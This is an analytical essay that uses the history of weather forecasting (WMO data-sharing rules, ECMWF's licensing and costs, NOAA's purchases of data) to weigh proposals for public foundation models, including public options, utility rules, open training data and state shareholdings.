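# Public provision of foundation models, judged by the record of weather forecasting

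## What a public foundation model would be, and how weather forecasting is organised

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many uses. The same model can answer a student's question, draft a contract, write software and summarise a patient's notes. A few companies build the most capable models and sell access to them. Academics, campaigners and, lately, politicians have proposed that governments supply these models as a public service, like roads and postal delivery, or require the companies to supply them on public terms.

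Weather forecasting has run on a mixture of that sort for decades. Governments pay for most of the observing and run the big forecasting models. The public gets a basic forecast and warnings of dangerous weather, and companies sell more specialised forecasts based largely on the same public data. In the United States the public part came first. Congress created a Weather Bureau in 1890, and the National Research Council's *Fair Weather* (2003) dates the rapid growth of private forecasting to the return of military meteorologists from the Second World War. The record is long enough to test some claims people now make for and against public AI.

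### Models, weights and inference

Training is the expensive first stage. A developer assembles an enormous body of text, images or computer code, has the model predict missing pieces of it (typically the next word), and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, each time to improve its predictions slightly. After very many adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned from the data. A large model has billions of weights, stored in files that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model. After training, developers usually add a shorter round of post-training, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers, among other things, to make it more useful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

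Inference means running a finished model to answer a request. Each request uses computing power, so the model costs its operator money for as long as people use it.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes two ways developers give access to their models. Some put the weights on a model hub, a website from which anyone may download them, and a model released this way is called open-weight. Others keep the weights to themselves and let outside programmers send requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API). A customer who builds a product on an API then depends on the owner's prices and rules.

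Open weights are useless to nearly everyone without inference, tooling and an interface, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*. They compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that an ordinary reader must hire a private guide to find anything.

A model also sits in the middle of a longer supply chain. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) divides that chain into hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. In its 2023 example, a person types a question into ChatGPT, an application, which calls on a model, GPT-4. The model runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made. A government could intervene at any of these layers, and proposals with the same label often target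 different ones.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026, would define foundation models as those that have at least a billion parameters (roughly, weights), train on broad data, generate outputs and adapt to many uses, according to a summary on Alston Privacy, a law firm's site. Its duties would fall on providers that cross one of several thresholds, such as ten million monthly users. The bill exempts fully open-source models.

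### Four policies under one name

The Public AI Network (2024), an advocacy group, credits the phrase "public AI" to the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. The group says a public AI system must be accessible to everyone for free or at cost, ultimately controlled by the public, and funded to run permanently. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) define public AI as publicly accessible models "funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". They add that a model with the same weights may be public, private or open-source, depending on who pays for it, who runs it and who answers for it.

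Definitions this broad cover very different policies. Most are public provision, meaning a public body builds, owns or pays for the model or the service that runs it. Utility regulation instead works by public mandate, a legal duty to supply a service on stated terms, and it can leave every model privately owned.

The least intrusive form of provision is public money for open weights. *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets out a plan of this kind. It would have governments fund fully open models (open in their code and training data as well as their weights), supply public computing power to the people who build them, and pay to train and keep the staff. The models would include one state-of-the-art "capstone model" and smaller specialised ones. The plan does not call for public ownership of the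 whole supply chain, and its "gradient of publicness" grades each project from fully public to fully private. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the Canadian government should redirect its $2 billion computing strategy from attracting private capital towards a fully open public model. "Nationalized" here means that the nation would build and pay for the model, without taking over any company.

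Tan and colleagues want governments that release open weights to also fund inference, deployment and post-training, so that people without their own computing power can use the models. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, already offers a small version of this. It pools donated computing power from several countries and gives free access to public models such as Switzerland's Apertus. It serves a public purpose but relies on donations. A state-backed inference service could run any good open-weight model, including one trained by a private company.

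The public option is more ambitious. Narechania and Sitaraman define a public option as a publicly provided good or service that exists alongside private ones and comes at a set price, like a public swimming pool or parcel post. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) apply the idea to the models themselves. They propose a federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, patterned on the agency that runs public health insurance in the United States. It would develop and maintain foundation models and offer them to all American consumers at a reasonable price. It might also run a basic chatbot and leave customised assistants and corporate systems to private firms. For scale, they point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. The comparison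 dates from a time when OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option for cloud computing and data, which are lower in the supply chain than models, so that researchers and smaller firms could train models without renting computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Their proposal does not require a public model.

Utility-style duties come from the law of railways, telephones and electricity. Under a nondiscrimination rule, a company that owns a foundation model would have to serve every business that builds on it, including its own, on equal terms and at equal prices. Regulators sometimes also set the price. Structural separation goes further and bars the company from neighbouring lines of business, as the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake. Sitaraman and Narechania think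 separation is easier to enforce, because officials only have to check whether the company is in the forbidden line of business. They also discuss interoperability rules, like those that let customers keep their telephone number when they change provider. A common API would similarly let software written for one company's model work with another's.

Several later proposals apply these ideas specifically to foundation models. In Vanderbilt University's *AI Neutrality* (2026), Asad Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan recommend a neutrality requirement like net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider may not favour some traffic over the rest. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) would bar unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. The socialist magazine Jacobin had already argued more broadly for regulating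 the models like electricity supply, in *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025).

The literature also includes proposals for a "CERN for AI" and an "Airbus for AI", named after the European physics laboratory and aircraft maker. Both call for several countries to act together. They specify who would provide the models more clearly than what the public would receive.

### Shares in AI companies

In June 2026 the American debate over public ownership turned to a government stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont (no connection with Nathan Sanders's proposals) published the text of a bill that month. As Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill would give the federal government half of every AI company with yearly sales above $200 million, through a one-time tax paid in the company's stock. A public fund would hold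 the shares and could not sell them. It would help to fund education, health care and housing, and pay dividends to taxpayers, which the senator estimates would start at about $1,000 a person. The president would appoint a seven-member board to oversee the fund, subject to Senate confirmation.

In the same weeks, President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership with the American public", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet the senator. Altman favoured public equity in AI companies but would not support 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership…* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). By early July he was suggesting 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake…* (Moon, 2026).

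A public shareholding in an AI company gives the public money and, in Senator Bernie Sanders's version, votes, which he wants so that the board can stop developments that would harm people. The company still builds the model, sets the price and decides who gets access, unless the board uses its votes to change that. The shareholding itself does not give anyone a new service. A government could own half of every AI company without supplying a public model, and it could supply one without owning any shares.

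Politicians don't always separate public ownership from utility regulation. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, called for both in the same set of speeches, according to Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), published in August 2026, proposed an outright takeover. That would turn existing private models into public ones, whereas a public option would add a new model beside them.

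### How a weather forecast gets made

Weather data already plays a small part in the AI proposals. Sitaraman and Narechania cite it as public data that governments should keep out of private ownership, but data is only the first stage of forecasting.

Weather forecasting begins with measurements of temperature, pressure, wind and moisture from ground stations, ships, buoys, airliners, radars, satellites and balloon-borne instruments (radiosondes). In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the civilian weather satellites and includes the National Weather Service, does most of this work. In Europe, each country's national weather service, such as Britain's Met Office, Météo-France or Germany's Deutscher Wetterdienst, runs its own stations, balloons and radars. EUMETSAT, which European states set up by treaty, operates the satellites they share.

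No country can forecast more than a day or so ahead from its own measurements, because its weather comes from elsewhere. Governments therefore exchange observations. The National Research Council dates the international agreement on full and open exchange to 1873, the year the International Meteorological Organization was founded. Its successor, the World Meteorological Organization, is a United Nations agency that sets the common formats and oversees the network that American and European services use to send their readings.

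Raw readings cannot start a forecast. They are patchy and slightly wrong, and a computer model needs a value for every point of the atmosphere at the same moment. Data assimilation supplies those values by combining the new observations with the model's own previous forecast and giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Take a single temperature. The last forecast put it at 14 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees; a thermometer reads 11 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. Assimilation looks for the temperature x that makes the total misfit as small as possible, counting each gap in units of its typical error and squaring it:

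(x − 14)² / 2² + (x − 11)² / 1²

The answer is 11.6 °C, much nearer to the thermometer reading than to the previous forecast. A forecasting centre solves the same kind of problem for the whole atmosphere at once. It receives tens of millions of observations a day, but there are far more unknown values than observations, so it uses the previous forecast to help estimate the rest. The centres that run the global models do this step on the same supercomputers.

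The global model works forward in time from that starting state. Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in steps of a few minutes, out to ten days or more. The first operational forecasts of this type date from 1955. In the United States, the National Weather Service runs the Global Forecast System four times a day through its National Centers for Environmental Prediction. Most European countries jointly fund the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), founded in 1975, which runs a global model. Britain, France and Germany also run their own. Since 2025, ECMWF has operated a machine-learning model trained on past weather alongside its physics-based one. The centres then compare every forecast with the weather that followed, which meteorologists call verification.

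Human forecasters turn this output into warnings. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues them as part of its mission to protect life and property, and broadcasters and private companies help pass them on. In Europe, ECMWF does the modelling and sends its forecasts to the national services, but issues no public warnings itself. A gale warning for Brittany, for example, comes from Météo-France.

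Tailored services come last. An airline wants to know the winds at cruising height, an electricity trader wants a forecast of tomorrow's output from wind farms, and a highway department wants to know when to salt the roads. The United States leaves most of this work to private firms. In Europe, some national weather services, including the Met Office, compete with private firms to sell these forecasts.

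Together, these bodies are usually called the weather enterprise, which includes the universities that do much of the research and train the meteorologists. Their roles are not clearly separated. The National Research Council found that government, academia and business all use shared data, modelling and distribution channels, and that by 2003 cheaper computing had already moved some sophisticated modelling from government machines to desktop computers.

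### The weather chain and the AI chain

Each step has a nearest counterpart in the making and selling of a foundation model, though some of the counterparts are distant.

| Weather forecasting | Nearest counterpart in AI | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Training data: text, images, code, people's ratings of answers | Partial |
| International exchange of observations | Training data that developers share openly | Weak |
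| Supercomputers at forecasting centres | Computing power: chips and cloud services | Close for training, weak for inference |
| Data assimilation | Updating a model, or the material it consults, with new information | Very weak |
| Global model | Base model, before anyone adapts it to a particular use | Partial |
| Verification | Evaluation: tests of ability and of safety | Partial |
| Warnings | Safety notices about a model's flaws or misuse | Weak |
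| Tailored services | Applications | Close |

The gains and losses from a public layer are the differences between an AI market that has one and the same market without it. Safety improves if the serious harm people suffer from models' errors and misuse is lower for the same amount of use. Robustness improves if a smaller share of users loses service or gets the same wrong answer when a provider fails, withdraws a model or ships a faulty one. Innovation benefits if more new products and methods appear each year and frontier models, the most capable of their time, improve at least as fast as they would without the layer.

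## Sharing data, and the disputes over charging for it

For more than a century, weather services exchanged their observations free of charge, each getting everyone else's in return. This exchange made possible the first global computer forecasts, which the United States began running in September 1974 (Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues, *WMO Data Exchange*, 2021).

### How free exchange nearly ended

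In the 1980s several governments began to treat their weather services partly as businesses and told them to earn some of their income. Zillman, who was president of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) from 1995 to 2003, describes what followed in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* (2019). Services that had long cooperated began to compete and restricted their data. By the early 1990s WMO was close to what Zillman calls an international data war.

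Some countries withheld data for commercial reasons, according to the National Research Council. American law requires the National Weather Service to give its data, including data from abroad, to anyone for no more than the cost of supplying it. American companies could therefore get European observations very cheaply and sell forecasts in Europe for less than the European services, which had to earn back the cost of collecting the data.

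Delegates to WMO's 1995 congress agreed on a compromise after three weeks of negotiation. *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)* divides weather data into two classes. Members "shall" exchange the first class, essential data, with no conditions on its use and no charge beyond the cost of copying and delivery. The minimum list of essential data includes six-hourly readings from a basic network of ground stations, all available reports from ships, buoys, aircraft and weather balloons, severe weather warnings, and some satellite data. It is meant to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres, which is enough to start a global model but coarse for a local forecast.

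Additional data is the other data that WMO's programmes need. Members "should" share that too, but they may forbid its re-export for commercial purposes from the receiving country or, if that country belongs to an economic bloc, from the bloc. Universities get both classes free for non-commercial work.

The resolution's guidelines also allow a weather service to export the output of a global model, whatever conditions came with the input data. But a product from which someone could easily recover the additional data carries the same conditions as the data itself. If a country ignores the conditions, the service that supplied the additional data may stop sending it to that country.

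Zillman regards the resolution as a rescue of free exchange. Weiss (2002), in *Borders in Cyberspace*, regards it as a defeat, and quotes a 2001 National Research Council study which found that it "substantially decreased the amount of data member nations made freely available". Zillman's baseline is the collapse that delegates feared, while Weiss's is the open exchange of earlier decades. Neither view is backed by a measurement, since the council's 2003 report noted that nobody had formally evaluated the resolution's effect on access.

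### The return to open data

WMO (2021) replaced Resolution 40 with a single policy covering weather, climate, water, oceans, ice, the composition of the atmosphere and space weather. It kept the two classes of data but renamed them core and recommended. Members must share core data freely and should share recommended data, though they may still place conditions on recommended data. Governments also keep the right to decide how much they release, but WMO warns that international exchange cannot last without reciprocity.

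Countries with a duty to share weather observations still need money to make them. Riishojgaard and colleagues report that observations had become sparser over the previous 20 years in many parts of the world, especially in developing countries. WMO has since set minimum standards for a basic global network, and it helps run a fund that pays for observing in poorer countries.

The largest change in Europe came when ECMWF, the jointly funded forecasting centre, stopped selling data licences. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, 2026) describes the change, and all but one of its authors are ECMWF staff. The member states had asked for the licences in the 1980s, to earn a return on public money and to keep their own weather services as the main distributors. Customers paid according to the number of weather variables, the area and the level of detail, and could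 not pass the data on. Between 2008 and 2025 the licences brought in about €135 million.

The ban on redistributing data was hard to enforce. Customers were allowed to sell charts and other products if nobody could recover the original numbers from them, so some made trivial changes to the data and called the result a new product. ECMWF learned of many suspected breaches from the customers' competitors.

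European Union policy was meanwhile moving towards free public data, and in December 2019 ECMWF's council voted to open the forecasts in stages. Since 1 October 2025 its whole catalogue of current forecasts has carried a licence that lets anyone reuse and resell the data if they credit the source. ECMWF produces more than 400 terabytes a day and could not afford to send all of it to everyone. It offers a large subset as a free download and charges for delivery to customers who want everything, on a schedule and with round-the-clock support.

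The early results are good. In the first six months, more than 93% of the paying organisations kept a service agreement. Monthly downloads from ECMWF's free portal rose from 833 terabytes in June 2025 to 1,292 in November, according to ECMWF's *Open Data Transition*. The licence also allows others to widen access. Open-Meteo announced in *ECMWF transitions to open data* that it would redistribute the main forecast at its full nine-kilometre resolution. Six months is a short test, though, since most contracts run for a year. Pidduck and colleagues wonder whether customers will keep paying as free forecasts from AI models improve.

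Invest in Denmark's *Danish free weather data* sets out a release in six phases between 2020 and 2023. The Danish state provided extra money for the release, whereas ECMWF had no additional budget and relied on service charges.

### Did charging hold back Europe's weather companies?

The best-known evidence against charging comes from Weiss, who compared the private weather business on the two sides of the Atlantic in about 2000.

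| Commercial weather companies | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly receipts | $400–700 million | $30–50 million |
| Companies | 400 | 30 |
| Employees | 4,000 | 300 |

The gap was about as wide in weather-risk contracts, which pay out for events such as a mild winter that cuts a gas company's sales. Over five years, firms wrote about $9.7 billion of these contracts in North America and $721 million in Europe. Since the two economies were about the same size, Weiss concluded that the "primary reason" was the restrictive data policies of several European weather services.

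Weiss supported this with a 2000 study by the consultancy PIRA for the European Commission. It covered all public sector information, including maps, company registers and weather data. PIRA estimated that EU governments invested €9.5 billion a year in such information and that the economy got €68 billion of value from it. The American figures were €19 billion and €750 billion. For each euro of public investment, the estimated value was about €7 in Europe and €39 in the United States.

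PIRA could not observe economic value directly and estimated it from aggregate statistics. Its results also vary with the measure. The American market is eleven times as large as Europe's by the table's figures, but PIRA put the ratio at up to five in a passage that Weiss quotes.

The company figures are weaker still as evidence for the "primary reason". Weiss worked for the US National Weather Service and defends its data policy, though the paper carries a disclaimer that the views are personal. The figures came from two trade associations, one of American weather companies and one of European data users, and their members stood to gain from free data. The numbers are also round, with exactly ten employees per company in both columns, so they look more like estimates than counts.

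The European total of 300 employees almost certainly leaves out the commercial arms of the national weather services. Those services sold many of the forecasts that private companies sold in America, which explains part of the gap between Europe and America. The United States also had a single national market with one main language, and its private forecasting industry had been growing since the 1940s.

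Later figures make the comparison look worse. data.europa.eu's *Europe looses 300 million Euro per year in taxation* (2009), an unsigned article that supports Weiss, put the market in 2006 at $1.4 billion in the United States and $650 million in Europe. That is a ratio of about two to one. The article also gives growth rates since 2000 of 17% a year for the United States and 1.2% for Europe. Working backwards from those rates gives markets in 2000 of

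1,400 / 1.17⁶ ≈ $546 million in the United States

650 / 1.012⁶ ≈ $605 million in Europe

The American figure agrees with Weiss's. The European figure is at least twelve times his, so the two must be counts of different things. If the 2009 article is right, Europe was not behind the United States in 2000, and the case against charging would have to rest on Europe's slower growth afterwards.

By 2003 the claim had softened. Weiss (2003), in *Conflicting International Public Sector Information Policies*, called the difference in data policy "a significant contributor".

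European countries that changed their policy while their language, economy and climate stayed the same provide a better test. Of these, the Netherlands best supports Weiss's argument. The Dutch government separated the commercial arm of its weather service in 1999 and then opened its data, charging only for distribution. Weiss reports that by 2003 the largest private weather company in Europe was Dutch, and that contracts insuring Dutch builders against bad weather accounted for much of the recent growth in European weather-risk business.

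Weiss's table understates the growth. It lists $90 million for Europe in 2001, but the row and column totals both imply about $601 million, twelve times the figure for 2000. This growth is the most direct evidence in either paper that open data can create a market, but it covers only one year and one kind of contract. Weiss also does not say how large the Dutch company was before the data became free.

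The Norwegian Meteorological Institute earned little by charging for its data. It began selling observations and model output around 1990, according to *Public Sector Information at work*, by Lyng, the institute's chief legal officer, and Eliassen, a former director general. Few companies bought anything, and sales brought in about 2% of the institute's budget. The institute then cut its prices, but sales did not rise.

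The Norwegian result is a problem for both sides. Charging raised hardly any money, but Weiss also argues that demand for information responds strongly to price, and in Norway it did not. Perhaps the reduced price was still too high, or having to negotiate a licence put companies off. Evidence from satellite pictures supports the idea that making data free affects demand differently from making it cheap. Pidduck and colleagues cite research showing that daily downloads from the American Landsat archive rose more than a hundredfold after it dropped its charges in 2008.

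Some prices were high enough to stop a sale. Weiss describes a research company that bought the US weather record since 1948 for a little over $4,000. The German government quoted $1.5 million for Germany's much smaller postwar record, so the company didn't buy it and the government earned nothing.

Together, the European cases give good reason to think that high charges reduced use and raised little money, but they do not show that charging made Europe's weather industry a tenth the size of America's.

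### A worked example

The usual argument for free data is that once a government has paid for an observation, giving a copy to another user costs almost nothing. Charging any price therefore needlessly shuts out people who could have benefited from it.

Suppose a weather service spends 1,600 a year collecting a dataset that costs nothing to copy. A hundred firms could use it, and its value to them rises evenly from 0 for the least interested firm to 100 for the most interested.

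If the service gives the data away, all 100 firms use it and gain 50 each on average, or 5,000 altogether. After the cost of collection, society is better off by

5,000 − 1,600 = 3,400

Now suppose the service must recover its costs. At a price p, only the firms that value the data at more than p will buy it. There are 100 − p of them, so the service needs a price at which

p × (100 − p) = 1,600

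A price of 20 works, because 80 firms pay 20 each. Those firms value the data at 60 on average, or 4,800 in total, and the net benefit is

4,800 − 1,600 = 3,200

The missing 200 is the value that the other 20 firms would have got from the data, an average of 10 each.

Free supply is better so far, but taxpayers now have to pay the 1,600. Taxes do damage beyond the money they raise, because people work, invest or buy less to avoid them. If that loss is 12.5% of the revenue, it comes to 0.125 × 1,600 = 200, which cancels the advantage of free supply. Above 12.5%, charging is better, and many economists' estimates are higher than that.

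Spillovers can reverse the result again. A bus company that uses weather data to avoid icy roads also protects other drivers, who pay nothing for it. If taxation wastes 25% of what it raises, the waste is 400, and charging is better by 200. Free supply is better if each of the 20 excluded firms would have brought other people benefits of more than 10 on average.

A zero copying cost therefore justifies free data only if, in addition, spillovers are substantial, the cost of taxation is low, or there is reason to think that real charging schemes do worse than the one in the example. Weather data has obvious spillovers for safety. The National Research Council relies partly on these, arguing that a seller of weather information could not capture in its revenue all the value that society gets from it.

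Charging can produce much worse results. A price of 80 also recovers 1,600, but from only 20 firms, and leaves a net benefit of 200. A service maximizing its income would charge 50, lose half its users and leave a net benefit of 2,150. Officials do not know how much each firm values the data, so they can easily set the price far too high, as the German quotation suggests.

The example also assumes that customers pay the full cost, but European weather services recovered far less. Norway's recovered about 2% of its budget, and Weiss cites a German audit to show that data sales covered less than 1% of the weather service's spending. Half of the British Met Office's "commercial" revenue came from the Ministry of Defence, so one part of government was paying another. Taxpayers still bore nearly all the cost, and the price kept users away. For weather data, the small revenue from sales is a stronger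 argument for free supply than the low cost of copying.

PIRA went further and argued that governments would gain financially, because extra tax revenue would exceed the lost sales before the European market had doubled. The example shows no comparable growth, since making the data free raises its total value by only about 4%, from 4,800 to 5,000. PIRA's argument depends on products that no existing firm has thought of, and their value is hard to estimate in advance.

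ECMWF's present system avoids part of the dilemma by charging for delivery instead of data. If 40 of the 100 firms would each pay 40 for a guaranteed service, and that service cost little to run, their payments would cover the 1,600, and everyone else could use the data for free. Pidduck and colleagues think this approach suits markets where customers care about speed and reliability and have few substitutes. ECMWF's service charges do not have to cover the full cost of its forecasts, because its member states fund the centre.

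### Data that weather services buy

The newer dispute is over data that governments buy from companies. NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, used to buy new instruments and run them. It increasingly buys readings instead, from companies that keep the equipment and the intellectual property, as Inside Climate News' *In NOAA Cuts Fallout, Private Companies Fill Weather Data Gaps* reports. In early 2025, for example, staff shortages stopped balloon launches at Kotzebue in Alaska, and the start-up WindBorne began selling data to the weather service from its own balloons, which stay up for months.

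Such a company wants to sell the same readings to other customers, such as private forecasters, who have no reason to pay if NOAA publishes them at once. A licence that allows NOAA to share the data freely therefore costs more, and the agency sometimes accepts a cheaper one that limits sharing. WindBorne's data was free to the public in 2025, but the company planned to hold some of it back for 48 hours as it grew. After that delay, the data would be useless to other forecasters but still useful for climate research. In 2020 NOAA signed a stricter contract with a company that had a highly regarded hurricane model. The contract barred the agency from releasing the model's forecasts to the public for five years.

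A restricted licence can let the government buy more observations for the same money if private customers share the cost. WindBorne's observations already cost less each than those from ordinary balloons, according to the head of the weather service's commercial data programme. But the restrictions leave forecasters outside the government worse off, and may do the same to other countries. A service that replaced its own balloons with data it could not pass on would have less to offer in the international exchange, and its government could then lose some of the foreign data that its forecasts depend on.

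The National Research Council suggested in 2003 that governments should buy private data for public systems only if the supplier proves the quality of its instruments and has a reasonable prospect of staying in business. For scientific data, the government should also acquire full rights to share the data within a fixed period, which would permit a short delay but not permanent secrecy.

AI forecasting has brought back restrictions similar to the old ones. Pidduck and colleagues found that Google's terms for its experimental WeatherNext forecasts closely follow ECMWF's abandoned licence. Users may freely share products made from the forecasts only if nobody can recover Google's data from them, and changing the colour or file format is not enough. Companies also train AI forecasting models on publicly funded reconstructions of past weather. In the World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather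 forecasts to deliver for development*, Stéphane Hallegatte calls for the new users to contribute "in kind and in cash" to the public data they depend on.

### Training data for foundation models

Collections of text, like weather data, are expensive to assemble and almost free to copy. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, already publishes free copies of billions of web pages, and many developers have trained models on them. But Common Crawl does not own the copyright in those pages, so it cannot give anyone permission to use them.

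Openly licensed corpora avoid that problem by including only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have released for reuse. In June 2025 the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, which contains eight terabytes of such text. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size. A public body could therefore build a competent small model without using disputed text. It is much less certain that it could build a frontier model this way, because frontier models need far more data.

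Leaving out copyrighted text can make a model worse, at least in smaller languages. In 2024 Norway's National Library and its research partners trained Norwegian language models with and without it. Newspapers and non-fiction books improved the results, while fiction seemed to make them slightly worse.

The law on training models on copyrighted text varies. A 2019 EU directive lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. In the United States the question is usually whether training counts as fair use, and early rulings differed. In February 2025 a court in Delaware rejected that defence for Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In June 2025 a federal judge in California accepted it for Anthropic's training on books the company had bought.

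The Ross case points to the main difference from weather data, which is that most owners of text have little use for what others would share in return. A government weather service shares its readings because it needs everyone else's. It has little other use for its own, which are worth little alone and go stale within hours. A newspaper sells its articles to readers, and a model trained on those articles may answer the same readers' questions. Unless the newspaper is building a model itself, it gains nothing from access to other newspapers' archives.

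Weather services stopped sharing data freely when they found a commercial use for it. The years before Resolution 40 are therefore a closer guide to how publishers are likely to behave than the century of free exchange that came earlier. Appeals to the common good are unlikely to be enough to persuade publishers to share data when doing so helps a competitor.

The worked example also needs to change for copyrighted text, because it assumes that the government will keep collecting the data whether or not anyone pays. Sales of books and newspapers help pay for new ones, so supplying their text free could reduce the amount of new text as well as the income of current copyright owners. This is a reason to pay for copyrighted text, but not necessarily to charge everyone who uses a public collection of it.

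Resolution 40's two classes could still be useful. The essential class could cover text that governments already control, such as laws, court judgments, parliamentary debates and publicly funded reports. Governments would release this text in good order for any purpose, and national libraries could add digitised books that are out of copyright. Commercially owned text would be closer to additional data, available on agreed conditions. The resolution's rule about recoverable data is also relevant, because a model that can reproduce whole articles threatens their owner more than one that has learned only general patterns from them.

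Permission to share data does not help where nobody has collected any, as with weather observations in poor countries. Many languages have little written material online, so a public programme would have to pay for scanning, recording and transcription. For text that already has an owner, it would face the same choice of licence as NOAA. The right to train one public model on a newspaper archive should cost less than the right to publish the archive for every developer to use. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's plan for models with open training data would need the more expensive licence or have to leave the archive out.

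## Building and running the core model

A government that has secured its data still has to pay for a model, computers to run it, and people to keep improving both. ECMWF, Europe's joint weather forecasting centre, publishes audited accounts that give a good idea of what this costs.

### What a forecasting centre costs

Thirty-five governments support ECMWF, 23 as full members and 12 as co-operating states. According to ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024*, they contributed £62.7 million that year, an average of £1.8 million each. The centre's total revenue was £189.2 million, but much of that had little to do with the main forecast. It included £82.3 million for outside projects, such as the climate and air-quality services that ECMWF runs for the European Union, and £16.6 million of staff taxes that the centre records as both income and expense.

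Without the outside projects and the staff taxes, ECMWF spent about £87 million, or roughly $110 million:

| Core spending in 2024 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Staff pay | 33 |
| Pensions and medical cover for former staff | 15 |
| Computing | 24 |
| Buildings | 9 |
| Other | 6 |
| Total | 87 |

People cost twice as much as computing. The states' contributions covered 72% of the total, and data sales and other income covered the rest.

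The £87 million is a fair estimate of the cost of the modelling step alone, but it is less than the full cost of a forecast. Britain, Italy and Germany provide most of the centre's premises free, and other budgets pay for the satellites, balloons and ground stations.

ECMWF's computers can do 30 million billion calculations a second, and the centre reserves a quarter of that capacity for its member states, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Supercomputers wear out or become outdated within several years, so ECMWF has to keep buying new ones. It ordered the current machine in December 2019 under a four-year contract worth over €80 million, according to *ECMWF opens new data center to house Atos supercomputer in Italy* (Data Center Dynamics). The agreement expires in October 2027, according to a tender notice on Stotles, a procurement site, and the centre spent part of 2026 asking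 its 35 governments to pay for a successor.

The model itself also needs regular replacement. ECMWF introduced one version of its physics-based model in November 2024 and had the next ready by September 2025. It then planned about seven months of preparation and testing, according to a presentation by Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026). The new version went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), 18 months after the previous one. Among other improvements, it is better at moving heavy showers from the sea onto land, whereas the old version tended to leave them in one place.

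Machine learning has been cheap by comparison. In 2023 the member states set aside £8.4 million for a four-year programme, and by 2025 the centre had two AI models in daily use. ECMWF reports that they beat the physics-based model on most measures, typically with 5–15% smaller errors several days ahead. The programme cost so little because the centre already owned the training data, a reconstruction of the weather since 1979 built with decades of public spending. The centre keeps the physics-based model partly because it uses a nine-kilometre grid, which is finer than the 31-kilometre grid used for the set of 51 AI forecasts that shows uncertainty.

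### The American system

The United States runs its Global Forecast System on twin supercomputers in Virginia and Arizona. Each is about half as fast as ECMWF's, according to NOAA's *Increased computing power will enable a significant upgrade*. ExecutiveGov reports that the contract for the two machines is worth up to $505 million over up to ten years, or about $50 million a year at those maximums. The machines also run the government's other operational weather models, so the cost of running the global model is hard to separate.

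In April 2026 the National Weather Service proposed introducing a new version of its global model that October. It invited public comments for a month and promised 30 days' notice before any change (Yang, 2026, *Public Information Statement 26-29*). The new version would reduce the grid spacing from 13 kilometres to nine, which ECMWF's model already uses, and would simulate the ocean and sea ice together with the atmosphere.

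The American and European centres are now making opposite choices about computers. In July 2026 NOAA announced that it would move its operational models to Google's commercial cloud by December 2027. It expects newer chips and the ability to add computing power during hurricane season. ECMWF wants another machine of its own. Its *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* argues that this would make Europe less dependent on outside infrastructure. NOAA will still choose the model, run it and be responsible for the forecast, so a public model does not have to run on publicly owned computers. But without its own machines, NOAA will have less bargaining power when Google's contract comes up for renewal.

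### The public language models

Public language models have no equivalent of ECMWF. Several countries have built their own, mostly with small teams and borrowed time on scientific supercomputers.

Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is the best known. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, led the consortium that built it and published its weights, data and training code. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average) in more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the text was not in English, according to a copy of the announcement posted as *Switzerland government release full FOSS LLM under Apache 2.0*.

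These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the computing bill. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

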